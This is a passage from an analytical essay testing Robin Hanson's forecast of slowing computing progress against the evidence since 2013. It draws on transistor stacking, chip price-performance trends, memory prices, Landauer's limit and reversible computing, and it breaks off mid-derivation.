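Even when stacked logic arrives, each doubling will require twice as many layers. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang has said that stacking could double, triple or quadruple transistor counts without further shrinking, according to TrendForce. A quadrupling is two doublings, or four equivalent years. Huawei projects a density of at least 400 million transistors per square millimeter by 2035. Reaching 400 million from 155 million in 2025 means one doubling every 7.3 years, a slowdown factor of 3.7 in the hardware alone, before any losses in software. Huawei is an unfavorable case, because US sanctions keep it from buying the most advanced manufacturing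 equipment. But its plan is hard to reconcile with Hanson's assumption of steady gains at the lowest level.

### Does stacking make transistors cheaper?

The commenter's objection under Hanson's post concerned manufacturing steps. Shrinking transistors lets a manufacturer make more of them with roughly the same steps. If a new process doubles the transistors on a wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are made) and raises the cost of the wafer by 40 percent, each transistor costs 0.7 times as much as before. While this lasted, shrinking lowered the cost of making a transistor by 20 to 30 percent a year, according to the economist Kenneth Flamm, so the cost halved every two to three years. Bonding a second finished wafer on top also doubles the transistors, but it roughly doubles the processing too. IBM's new design needs two wafers instead of one (Shilov, 2026, *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops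 0.7nm-class technology*).

Huawei's density figure can mislead. The chip analyst Ian Cutress, quoted in Wccftech's *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore’s Law*, pointed out that density measures transistors per unit of area, not volume. If both layers of the Kirin chip cover its full area, Huawei uses twice as much silicon for 54 percent more transistors, which is 30 percent more silicon per transistor, before the cost of bonding and faulty chips.

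Flash memory is an exception. Its vertical channels run through alternating conducting and insulating layers, with a memory cell wherever a channel crosses a conducting layer, so one channel makes many cells. SemiAnalysis reports that adding layers is the cheapest way to scale flash. The objection therefore holds for logic made from separately processed wafers, but not for stacking in general. The commenter had allowed for an exception if the process became dramatically cheaper.

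A bigger problem for both sides is that shrinking transistors may have stopped making them cheaper before the exchange took place. According to Zvi Or-Bach, Google's Milind Shah reported at a 2023 engineering conference that the cost per transistor, which used to fall to 0.7 times its previous level with each generation, had stayed flat since the 28-nanometer process. Or-Bach had argued the same in 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates mass production at 28 nanometers to 2012 and says that Shah's figures show a slight rise in cost since then. Tingbo He likewise describes the cost as flat at advanced processes and rising at the most advanced.

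Or-Bach runs a company that develops stacked chips, and Huawei cannot buy the best equipment for shrinking transistors, so both have reasons to stress the point. According to Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM had warned earlier that all the graphs of rising transistor costs came from a single report based on a model, and that manufacturers publish little data. Shah's finding is better evidence than a model alone because Google buys many chips. It seems more likely than not that shrinking transistors stopped making them cheaper around 2012, though the exact trend since is uncertain.

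If a dollar had already stopped buying more transistors when Hanson wrote his argument, its first step was failing in one sense, even though transistors kept getting smaller and more numerous. Users can still get more computing per dollar if each transistor switches faster, uses less energy or does more useful work.

### Specialized chips

Designers get more useful work from each transistor by building a chip for one kind of task. A general-purpose processor uses much of its area and energy to fetch and schedule instructions. A chip that only multiplies tables of numbers can use most of that area for multiplying.

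Amdahl's law applies here too, with p as the share of the work that the special chip can take over and n as how much faster it does that share. If a chip runs 80 percent of a program 50 times faster, the whole program speeds up 4.6 times. If it runs 99 percent of the program at that speed, the whole program speeds up 34 times. In equivalent years, the first program gains a little over four years and the second about ten. The first program can never speed up more than five times, however fast the special chip becomes.

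Specialization is worthwhile for work that is regular, common and stable enough to justify the cost of a new design. Tingbo He says this cost now exceeds a billion dollars for the most advanced chips. Neural networks meet all of these conditions, while a company's payroll software does not. Thompson doubted that specialized chips could make up for Moore's law overall, because its gains were so large that other sources of innovation will fall short in many fields. Much of the benefit of specialization also comes only once, because after a chip devotes most of its area to the task, further progress again depends mainly on better transistors and algorithms.

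Hanson's factors of four and two cover two kinds of software, but the real spread is wider. Gains for programs that depend on the clock speed of one processor had slowed by a factor of five or more before 2013, while a program moving to its first specialized chip can improve faster than Moore's law for several years. Any single figure is an average over such cases and depends on how people use their computers. If people shift their spending toward the tasks that gain the most, the average slowdown shrinks. But if fast tasks must wait for slow ones, as when a neural network depends on a serial program to prepare its data, the slow tasks take up a growing share of the time and the average slowdown increases.

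## How fast hardware has improved since 2013

By 2026, thirteen years of Hanson's half century had passed. His limit applies to users' gains in general. Nobody measures those directly, but researchers do measure how fast particular chips run and how much computing a dollar buys. A trend's slowdown factor is its doubling time divided by the two-year baseline. At a constant factor of four, thirteen years would have brought 1.6 doublings, or about three times as much computing.

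### The record since the nineteenth century

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, traced the cost of calculation from clerks with pencils to the personal computers of 2006, using data on 253 devices. One unit of computing power in his index is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several together, using addition speed for the early machines, formulas that combine speed and memory for the first electronic computers, and sets of test programs for recent ones. To calculate costs, he assumed 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and included estimates of running costs.

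An index that links different tests could drift over such a long period. As a check, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. By one of the older formulas, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion by the linked index.

Nordhaus found that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since hand calculation, which is 41 to 46 doublings. The low figure measures raw speed, and the high one measures the cost of computing relative to wages, which rose while machines became cheaper. Almost all of the gain came after a break in the trend that he dated to about 1944, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. After 1945, computing performance doubled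 about every year and a half. At that pace 25 doublings take 39 years, so a gain as large as the one on the steady trajectory has happened before.

The cost of computing fell unevenly after the war, halving every 1.5 to 1.9 years between 1945 and 1975, every 3.2 years between 1975 and 1985, and then about once a year until 2006. The slow decade has a slowdown factor of 1.6, and the fastest decade on record immediately followed it. Nordhaus could not settle the timing or cause of the slowdown. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasts, reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s followed by faster progress, though their data overlap with Nordhaus's.

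A slow decade is therefore weak evidence of a permanent slowdown. A two-year doubling is also a lenient baseline for price-performance, because computing per dollar improved about twice as fast between 1985 and 2006. Taking those years as normal would roughly double the price-performance factors that follow.

### Ordinary processors

In 2017, AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* reported that the cheapest hardware was becoming ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years, compared with every 4 years over the previous quarter century. That is 2.5 to 4 times slower than the older trend, but only 1.5 to 2.4 times slower than a two-year doubling. The data were poor. Grace (2017), who announced the result, described conflicting numbers everywhere and called it a "cursed investigation." The two best sources were Wikipedia's lists of theoretical speeds for graphics chips and a collection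 of benchmark scores. A later update, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, covered only graphics chips and found a tenfold fall in price in about 12.5 years, 1.9 times slower than a two-year doubling. The lowest launch price for a given amount of computing had not fallen since 2017, but it had also stalled between 2009 and 2011 before falling again.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 with better data. They began with CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most software, and took performance scores from SPEC, an industry body that tests computers on real programs such as compilers, chess engines and weather models. SPEC publishes speed scores, which measure how quickly a machine finishes one task, and rate scores, which measure how much work it gets through when it runs many copies at once.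 Only the rate scores fully reflect the benefit of having many cores. Both kinds come in versions for whole-number arithmetic and for the decimal arithmetic common in science. Coyle and Hampton matched the scores to inflation-adjusted chip prices and fitted trends that could change slope in 2005 and 2015.

Coyle and Hampton concluded that the fall in the cost of computing had slowed since the mid-2010s but not earlier. Their estimates for CPUs suggest that it slowed twice. Averaged over the four scores, the cost halved every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015 and every 21 years from 2015 to 2022. (They label their rates as percentages, but these are base-10 logarithms, so their 9.0 percent a year for 2005 to 2015 means that costs fell by about 19 percent a year.) A slowdown in the mid-2010s fits throughput better. Ignoring price, performance on the rate scores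 doubled about every two years from 2005 to 2015, in line with the baseline, and every 3.9 years after that.

A halving time of 21 years means a slowdown factor of nearly 11, far above Hanson's limit, but that average depends heavily on one of the four measures and on the choice of break years. The measure is speed on decimal arithmetic, which became more expensive after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have pushed up the price of chips that are good at it. Without that measure the factor is 3.9, and on the two rate scores alone it is 2.9 and 3.6. When Coyle and Hampton moved the break years to 2006, 2013 and 2017, the average cost stopped falling between 2013 and 2017 and then halved every 4.7 years, a slowdown factor of 2.4. They had prices for only 200 to 300 observations per score, and the last few years include the pandemic chip shortages.

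The trend for single tasks is more reliable because it doesn't depend on prices and rests on about 5,000 observations for each version. Speed on whole-number work, which includes databases and word processing, doubled every 2.4 years from 2000 to 2005, every 4.3 years from 2005 to 2015, and every 7.9 years since then. Decimal arithmetic has improved faster, doubling in speed every 5.2 years since 2015. Clock speeds have risen even more slowly, but designers have also got more work out of each cycle. Even so, speed gains for software that must do one thing after another have now slowed by almost exactly Hanson's factor of four, with 37 years of his half century left.

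Coyle and Hampton also looked at graphics processors, or GPUs, which have thousands of small arithmetic units and now do most AI work. The cost of 32-bit arithmetic on them halved every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022. Nobody has good figures for how much of the world's computing runs on GPUs, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If GPUs' share had reached 5 percent by the end of the period, the combined cost of computing would have halved every 16 years since 2015. If it had reached half, the cost would have halved every 3.6 years. The slowdown factor is therefore about eight or about two, depending on GPUs' share.

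### NVIDIA's datacenter chips

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 102 data center chips released between 2007 and 2025 by NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs. It fits an exponential trend to each characteristic, both for the fastest chip of each year and for the whole set. These trends include six years of progress from before Hanson's post.

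Among the fastest chips, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic grew by 69 percent a year, doubling every 1.3 years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, doubled only every 2.7 years. Launch prices doubled every 3.4 years, so performance per dollar grew more slowly. Arithmetic speed per dollar doubled about every 2.2 years, hardly slower than the baseline. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by 5.6 percent a year, doubling in nearly 13 years, which is a slowdown factor above six.

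On the same chips, arithmetic outgrew bandwidth by 30 percent a year, so the fastest chip of 2025 can do roughly 100 times as many operations per byte fetched as the fastest chip of 2007. A program gets the full benefit of the faster arithmetic only if it reuses each byte that much more, as neural networks often can. Across all 102 chips the gap is slightly smaller, with 16-bit arithmetic per dollar doubling every 2.0 years and bandwidth per dollar every 9.2 years.

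Much of the gain in arithmetic came from changes that NVIDIA can make only once. Chips before 2016 had no circuits for 16-bit numbers, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those chips' 32-bit speed instead. NVIDIA then added 16-bit hardware and, in 2017, tensor cores, which multiply small tables of numbers in a single step. Together, the two changes made 16-bit arithmetic about ten times faster, which accounts for 3.3 of the roughly 14 doublings that the trend implies for the whole period.

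Users who need more precise numbers gained less. Among NVIDIA's fastest chips, speed on 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations use, peaked in 2022 and has fallen since, as the company gave more of each chip to AI. AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times faster than NVIDIA's on 64-bit work, so the decline was NVIDIA's choice and not a physical limit.

Shortening the numbers further makes progress look even faster. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang has promoted a figure of a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years, which people call Huang's law. It compares 16-bit arithmetic on a 2016 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 chip, and assumes that the newer chip can skip half of its multiplications because half of the numbers are zero. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so shorter numbers account for a factor of four, and skipping zeros accounts for another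 factor of two. Without these, the gain is about 130-fold, or a doubling every 1.1 years, which still includes the gain from tensor cores.

All of these are peak speeds from specification sheets. NVIDIA calculates them at a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot, and programs that wait for memory never come near them. Speed per chip also rises when the chips themselves get bigger and hungrier. The fastest model of 2007 was rated at 171 watts and that of 2025 at 1,100, and NVIDIA's newest designs join two pieces of silicon and count as one chip. Measuring per dollar removes most of this effect, though it ignores the electricity bill. (Arithmetic per watt has risen faster than arithmetic per dollar.)

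Progress per dollar is hard to measure because NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its best chips and large customers negotiate. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of their per-dollar analysis. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation, which makes progress look slower than it was. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5 percent a year over the period. In constant dollars, memory bandwidth per dollar grew by about 8 percent a year and doubled in roughly nine years, which lowers its slowdown factor from 6.4 to about 4.4.

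### What buyers of AI chips get for a dollar

Launch prices do not show which chips people bought. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combined prices with sales estimates for 24 AI chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total computing power of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measured computing power as operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one.

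By this measure, price-performance rose by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate. AI chips have therefore been improving slightly faster than the steady trajectory, without the slowdown that AI Impacts saw in 2017. The computing used to train leading AI models has grown much faster, about fivefold a year, because developers also buy more chips and train for longer.

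Three years is a short time, however, and the gains were uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A trend line fitted to twelve quarters of data depends heavily on when that jump falls. Price-performance rose 2.5-fold over the two and three quarter years between the first and last quarters, which is closer to a doubling every two years.

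A comparison over a longer period gives a similar range. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's 2025 GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 and is about 200 times as powerful, which makes it 37 times better per dollar, a doubling every 1.7 years. But the factor of 200 appears to be based on the GB300's 4-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the B300, from the same generation, runs 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, whereas halving the bits normally doubles the speed. Adjusting for the number of bits does not remove this extra gain. Based on its 8-bit speed, the GB300 is about 120 times as powerful as the P100 and 22 times better per dollar, a doubling every two years.

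Price-performance also depends on profit margins, and NVIDIA's prices include a large one. Google and Amazon mostly design chips for their own data centers, so Epoch AI priced those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturers. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e provided two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the GB300 at the end of 2025, partly because its price leaves out a designer's profit. If competition forced NVIDIA to cut its margin, price-performance would jump without any better technology, but such jumps could not continue indefinitely. Cloud computing may already have had one. Coyle and Hampton found that Amazon's cloud prices in the United Kingdom fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market, and have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

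Inflation matters little for this series. Without the adjustment, growth is 45 percent a year instead of 49.

### Memory prices in 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before most of a steep rise in the price of memory. The market research firm TrendForce surveys the contract prices that large buyers pay for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It expected these prices to rise by 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90 to 95 percent for the first quarter of 2026. By July prices were at a record, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) put the third-quarter increase at 13 to 18 percent.

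Those three increases alone would more than triple the price. A tripling cancels 1.6 doublings, or about three equivalent years of progress. These are forecasts, but even half the predicted rise would leave buyers with much less memory for their money than in mid-2025.

AI is the main cause. Data centers are buying more memory of every kind, and the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips takes up factory capacity that would otherwise make ordinary DRAM. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are all building more factories, which usually ends a shortage, but TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) predicted that the gap between supply and demand would widen in 2027. A few years of high prices would hardly affect a forecast for 2213, but they make memory a worse bottleneck for now. Memory was already the slowest-improving part of an AI chip per dollar, and Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the shortage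 to make it fall further behind computing.

### Doubts about the recent pace

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, although NVIDIA has announced further chips with large gains. They think many of the improvements came from short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns. Lower precision is the clearest case. Designers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice before it reaches a single bit. That would add about two doublings, or four equivalent years, and only if AI models still worked with such crude numbers.

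Chip size is also close to a limit. NVIDIA's chips are often as large as manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, so the company now joins two together. A joined pair can do twice the work but needs twice the silicon, so this raises speed per chip much more than computing per dollar. Designers have also made room for AI circuits by giving less space to 64-bit arithmetic, but little of that space is left.

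Coyle and Hampton point to signs that transistor counts in ordinary processors are growing more slowly, which would remove the main source of extra cores. They also think progress in computing as a whole may pick up again as people use the cloud and new AI models more.

Past judgments about the pace of hardware progress have been unreliable, with some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Nordhaus wrote in 2007 that computing showed "no slackening of innovation," three years after clock speeds had stalled. In 2017 the cost of computing seemed to be falling at less than half its old rate, but AI chips then returned to about a two-year doubling. The sources of that recovery are known, and several are nearly exhausted. The best guess is that AI chips will improve more slowly over the next decade than over the last, unless designers find a new source of gains as large as tensor cores.

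### Slowdown factors since 2013

Hanson's limit of four has held so far for AI arithmetic and ordinary processor throughput. Single tasks have reached it, and memory bandwidth per dollar has exceeded it even after adjusting for inflation. He meant the limit as an average over what users get, and that average has probably stayed within it because people have shifted so much of their spending toward AI chips. In the table, a factor below one means faster progress than the baseline.

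| Measure | Source | Period | Doubling time (years) | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, fastest NVIDIA chips | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| AI chip computing per dollar, weighted by sales | Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 16-bit arithmetic per dollar, fastest NVIDIA chips | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Memory bandwidth, fastest NVIDIA chips | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
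| Transistors per chip | Intel's chief executive | about 2023 | 3 | 1.5 |
| GPU 32-bit arithmetic per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| CPU throughput | Coyle and Hampton | since 2015 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| CPU throughput per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 5.9 to 7.2 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| CPU speed on one whole-number task | Coyle and Hampton | since 2015 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, fastest NVIDIA chips, adjusted for inflation | Del Sozzo and colleagues, adjusted | 2007–2025 | about 9 | 4.4 |
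| The same, not adjusted for inflation | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| CPU computing per dollar, average of four scores | Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 21 | 11 |

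## Energy limits and reversible computing

The largest of Hanson's three slowdowns comes from energy. An ordinary chip turns all the electricity it uses into heat. Some of that heat comes from erasing information, and physics sets a minimum for the heat from erasing each bit. The gap between that minimum and the heat today's chips produce limits how many of the 25 doublings can come from better energy efficiency, meaning more operations per joule.

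### Landauer's limit

The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that any computer must give off a certain amount of heat for each bit it deletes, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* recounts. The amount follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy (roughly, disorder) never falls.

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Its entropy is then k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to 0 whatever it held before. That leaves the cell with one possible state and no entropy, so its surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

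Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Landauer's limit applies to operations that lose information, as most logic gates do. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three input pairs. Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy use for a gate whose inputs can always be worked out from its outputs, or for storing or moving a bit.

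Cooling a computer lowers Landauer's limit in proportion to the temperature. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), liquid nitrogen would reduce it by less than a factor of five. But the refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even an ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving, and real ones use far more. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the limit for its operating temperature, −269°C. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) uses a cooling efficiency at which removing one joule at about that temperature takes some 330 joules of electricity. On that figure, flipping the bit uses about 23 times the limit at room temperature, and its claimed million-fold advantage over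 today's chips shrinks to about three thousand-fold.

### How much room ordinary chips have

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites studies finding that computations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 but only every 2.7 years after that. The energy efficiency of graphics processors doing 32-bit arithmetic has also doubled about every 2.7 years. This is a slowdown factor of 1.35 relative to the two-year baseline.

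The recent pace of improvement in energy efficiency is unclear because news reports differ on the stacked chip design that IBM showed in June 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that the design is up to 70 percent more energy efficient than its 2021 predecessor. Greene (2026) reports in *This is the next jump in technology* that it uses 70 percent less energy, which would be a much bigger gain. If both figures are relative to the 2021 design, energy efficiency doubled every 6.5 years by Lee's figure and every 2.9 years by Greene's.

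Ho and colleagues estimated how far the trend can go in CMOS, the technology used in nearly all of today's chips. They looked at three ways a chip loses energy.

Switching transistors is the use of energy closest to Landauer's limit. Keeping a transistor's state reliable despite random disturbance from heat probably takes 10 to 100 times that limit. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They then count the switches in one operation on 4-bit numbers. A very lean multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time, so the lowest count is 30. The highest is 3,000, which allows for ten times as many transistors to control the calculation and assumes nearly all of them switch.

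Charging wires uses at least as much energy in current chips. This energy equals the wire's capacitance per unit length, times its length, times the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimeter hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and Ho and colleagues treat a tenfold reduction as optimistic. Wires get shorter as transistors shrink, but an industry roadmap projects that the spacing between transistor gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. Lowering the voltage offers the largest saving. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy by a factor of 49, but some engineers think that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, which would cut it only by a factor of two.

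Newer transistors leak little current when switched off because the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, which gives it much better control of the current. By one measurement, 80 billion of them, the number in NVIDIA's H100, would leak only about a hundredth of a watt in total. At 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor, a figure from older designs, the same number would leak 520 watts, most of the H100's rated 700 watts. Because the newer figure is so small, Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of their final sum, though leakage still keeps designers from lowering the voltage much further.

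With every quantity at the geometric midpoint of its range, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. Ordinary chips could therefore become about 200 times as efficient, an improvement of 7.6 doublings.

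The uncertainty is large, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. One standard deviation either way gives a range from about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold, or 5 to 10 doublings. Even the top of that range is far below 25 doublings. The estimate excludes several alternatives to present chips, including optical connections, computing inside the memory, and reversible designs.

### How much room Landauer's limit leaves

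Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in what they call a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated how much more energy-efficient chips could become if designers found a way past the limits of CMOS. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. That leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or 21.5 doublings.

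Ten erasures per operation is an optimistic assumption for ordinary logic. The lean 4-bit multiplier of Ho and colleagues contains 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, and an 8-bit version would need about four times as many. If each gate and adder loses about one bit, a multiplication erases around 100 bits, and the room for improvement shrinks by 3.3 doublings. A multiplier that erases only ten bits must use mostly reversible logic internally. If reliable switching takes ten times the minimum energy, the room shrinks by another 3.3 doublings.

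All these estimates start from recent chips, while the steady trajectory starts in 2013. At 2.7 years per doubling, energy efficiency doubled 3.7 times between 2013 and 2023 and 4.4 times between 2013 and 2025. The table adds these doublings to the estimated number remaining.

| Limit | Doublings left | Starting year | Total since 2013 | Year reached at 2.7 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
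| Ordinary chips (Ho and colleagues) | 7.6 | 2023 | about 11 | about 2044 |
| Landauer's limit, 100 erasures per operation, tenfold energy for reliability | 14.9 | 2025 | about 19 | about 2065 |
| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per operation (Davidson and colleagues) | 21.5 | 2025 | about 26 | about 2083 |

Ordinary chips can achieve fewer than half of the 25 doublings in energy efficiency. Irreversible computing of any kind can achieve all 25 only if its energy use falls almost to the theoretical minimum.

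### Hanson's date for the reversible revolution

Hanson expected gates to reach Landauer's limit by about 2035, which now looks far too early. Meeting that date would take 21.5 doublings of energy efficiency between 2025 and 2035, or one every five and a half months. Even if efficiency had kept to the older trend of doubling every 1.57 years from 2013, the 26 doublings in the table would have lasted until about 2054.

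Hanson was writing about single gates rather than whole arithmetic operations, but his date is still too early. The lowest-energy gates that Ho and colleagues list use about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, roughly 35,000 times Landauer's limit. Reaching the limit would require another 15 doublings of energy efficiency, which would take until the 2060s at the current pace.

Other estimates from the period varied widely because nobody agreed on how many bits a computation erases. Demaine and colleagues, counting from 2016, expected chips to reach the limit in under 18 years (by 2034) if every transistor discards a bit in each computation, and within 59 years (by 2075) if a 64-bit computation discards only 64 bits. However, the figures they print for a 2014 Intel processor imply about 8 and 49 years. They assumed a doubling every 1.57 years, so all of these times would be about 70 percent longer at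 the slower recent pace.

But designers may have a reason to change their approach well before gates reach Landauer's limit. If Ho and colleagues are right, ordinary chips will stop becoming more efficient around 2044, with a standard deviation of about six years. Hanson's date for chips reaching the thermodynamic minimum was wrong, but it was only about a decade earlier than this point, when chips might need a different way of saving energy.

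### When energy limits computing per dollar

Hanson's claim is mostly about what users can afford, so it concerns price-performance more than energy efficiency. Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in August 2023 at $30,000. Running it at full power for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000.

If the chip became free, the same work would cost $3,000 instead of $33,000, so computing per dollar could rise at most 11-fold without better energy efficiency. If energy efficiency also improved 200-fold, the work would cost $15, a total gain of 2,200-fold, or about 11 doublings from 2023. Arithmetic per dollar on NVIDIA's fastest chips doubled about every 2.2 years, which adds roughly 4.5 doublings for the decade before 2023. Ordinary chips could therefore deliver about 16 of the 25 doublings in computing per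 dollar, even if hardware were free. The other nine would require electricity to become hundreds of times cheaper, and its price has fallen much more slowly than that of hardware.

The limit would not matter for some time. If hardware costs per operation keep halving every two years and energy costs every 2.7 years until ordinary chips reach their limit around 2044, electricity would overtake hardware as the larger cost around 2045. Slower hardware progress would delay this, but competition could bring it forward, because much of the price of a chip is profit. Ho and colleagues note that the cost of power is already becoming comparable to the cost of making the chips.

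Adding power plants could still increase the total amount of computing in the world. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. They think solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply by another factor of about 3,000. None of this would make an individual operation cheaper unless electricity also became cheaper.

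### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered a computer that avoids his limit by never deleting anything. He concluded that the idea was a dead end, because the computer would have to record every step and the records would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the memory without erasing it. The computer runs the calculation forward and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the calculation backward, which returns the memory that held the intermediate results to its original blank state.

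Each step must be reversible for this to work. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and both original inputs are still available. Applying the gate again undoes the change. With enough spare bits, a computer can do any calculation with such gates.

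Running a calculation forward and then backward roughly doubles the number of steps and requires enough memory to hold all the intermediate results. In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by keeping only a few checkpoints and recomputing the rest from them. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, calculate the extra steps this takes. Each additional checkpoint doubles the length of calculation that the computer can clean up, but almost triples the number of steps. A calculation of 1,024 stages takes 2,047 steps on a machine with room for 1,024 checkpoints, but 59,049 under Bennett's scheme if there is room for only 11, though the best possible schedule takes fewer.

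In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says this trick takes no extra time, only slightly more memory and a few more background processors. That understates the overhead when memory is tight, because the background processors have to carry out all the extra steps, each of which uses some energy.

The best design usually erases some bits. Thumann and Soloveichik compare the energy of one erasure with the energy of one reversible step. If an erasure uses less energy, the computer should erase each checkpoint when it has finished with it. As the relative energy of an erasure rises, longer reversible stretches between erasures save energy. Suppose an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible step and there is room for four checkpoints. The best schedule then advances four stages with nine reversible steps and one erasure, which averages 4.25 steps' worth of energy per stage. Erasing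 every checkpoint would use nine steps' worth per stage.

The overhead of making a program reversible depends on its algorithm. Demaine and colleagues studied several ways to find the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. Making the standard Floyd-Warshall method fully reversible increases the memory it needs in proportion to the number of points, so a network of 1,000 points needs about 1,000 times as much. They also found a partly reversible version of a method based on matrix multiplication, which needs about the same memory as the original and erases about a thousandth as many bits. Programmers would therefore have to reconsider their algorithms, as they did for parallel chips.

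### Why slow switching saves energy

Today's transistors waste far more energy through the way they switch than through erasure, so avoiding erasure is not enough by itself. When a chip suddenly connects a wire of capacitance C to a supply at voltage V, charging the wire turns ½CV² into heat, regardless of the connection's resistance. When the wire discharges, the energy stored on it also becomes heat.

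An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually instead. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the formula for the loss, which takes only a few steps to derive. If the voltage rises evenly over a time T, the current is CV/T throughout. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, and over the time T this adds up to

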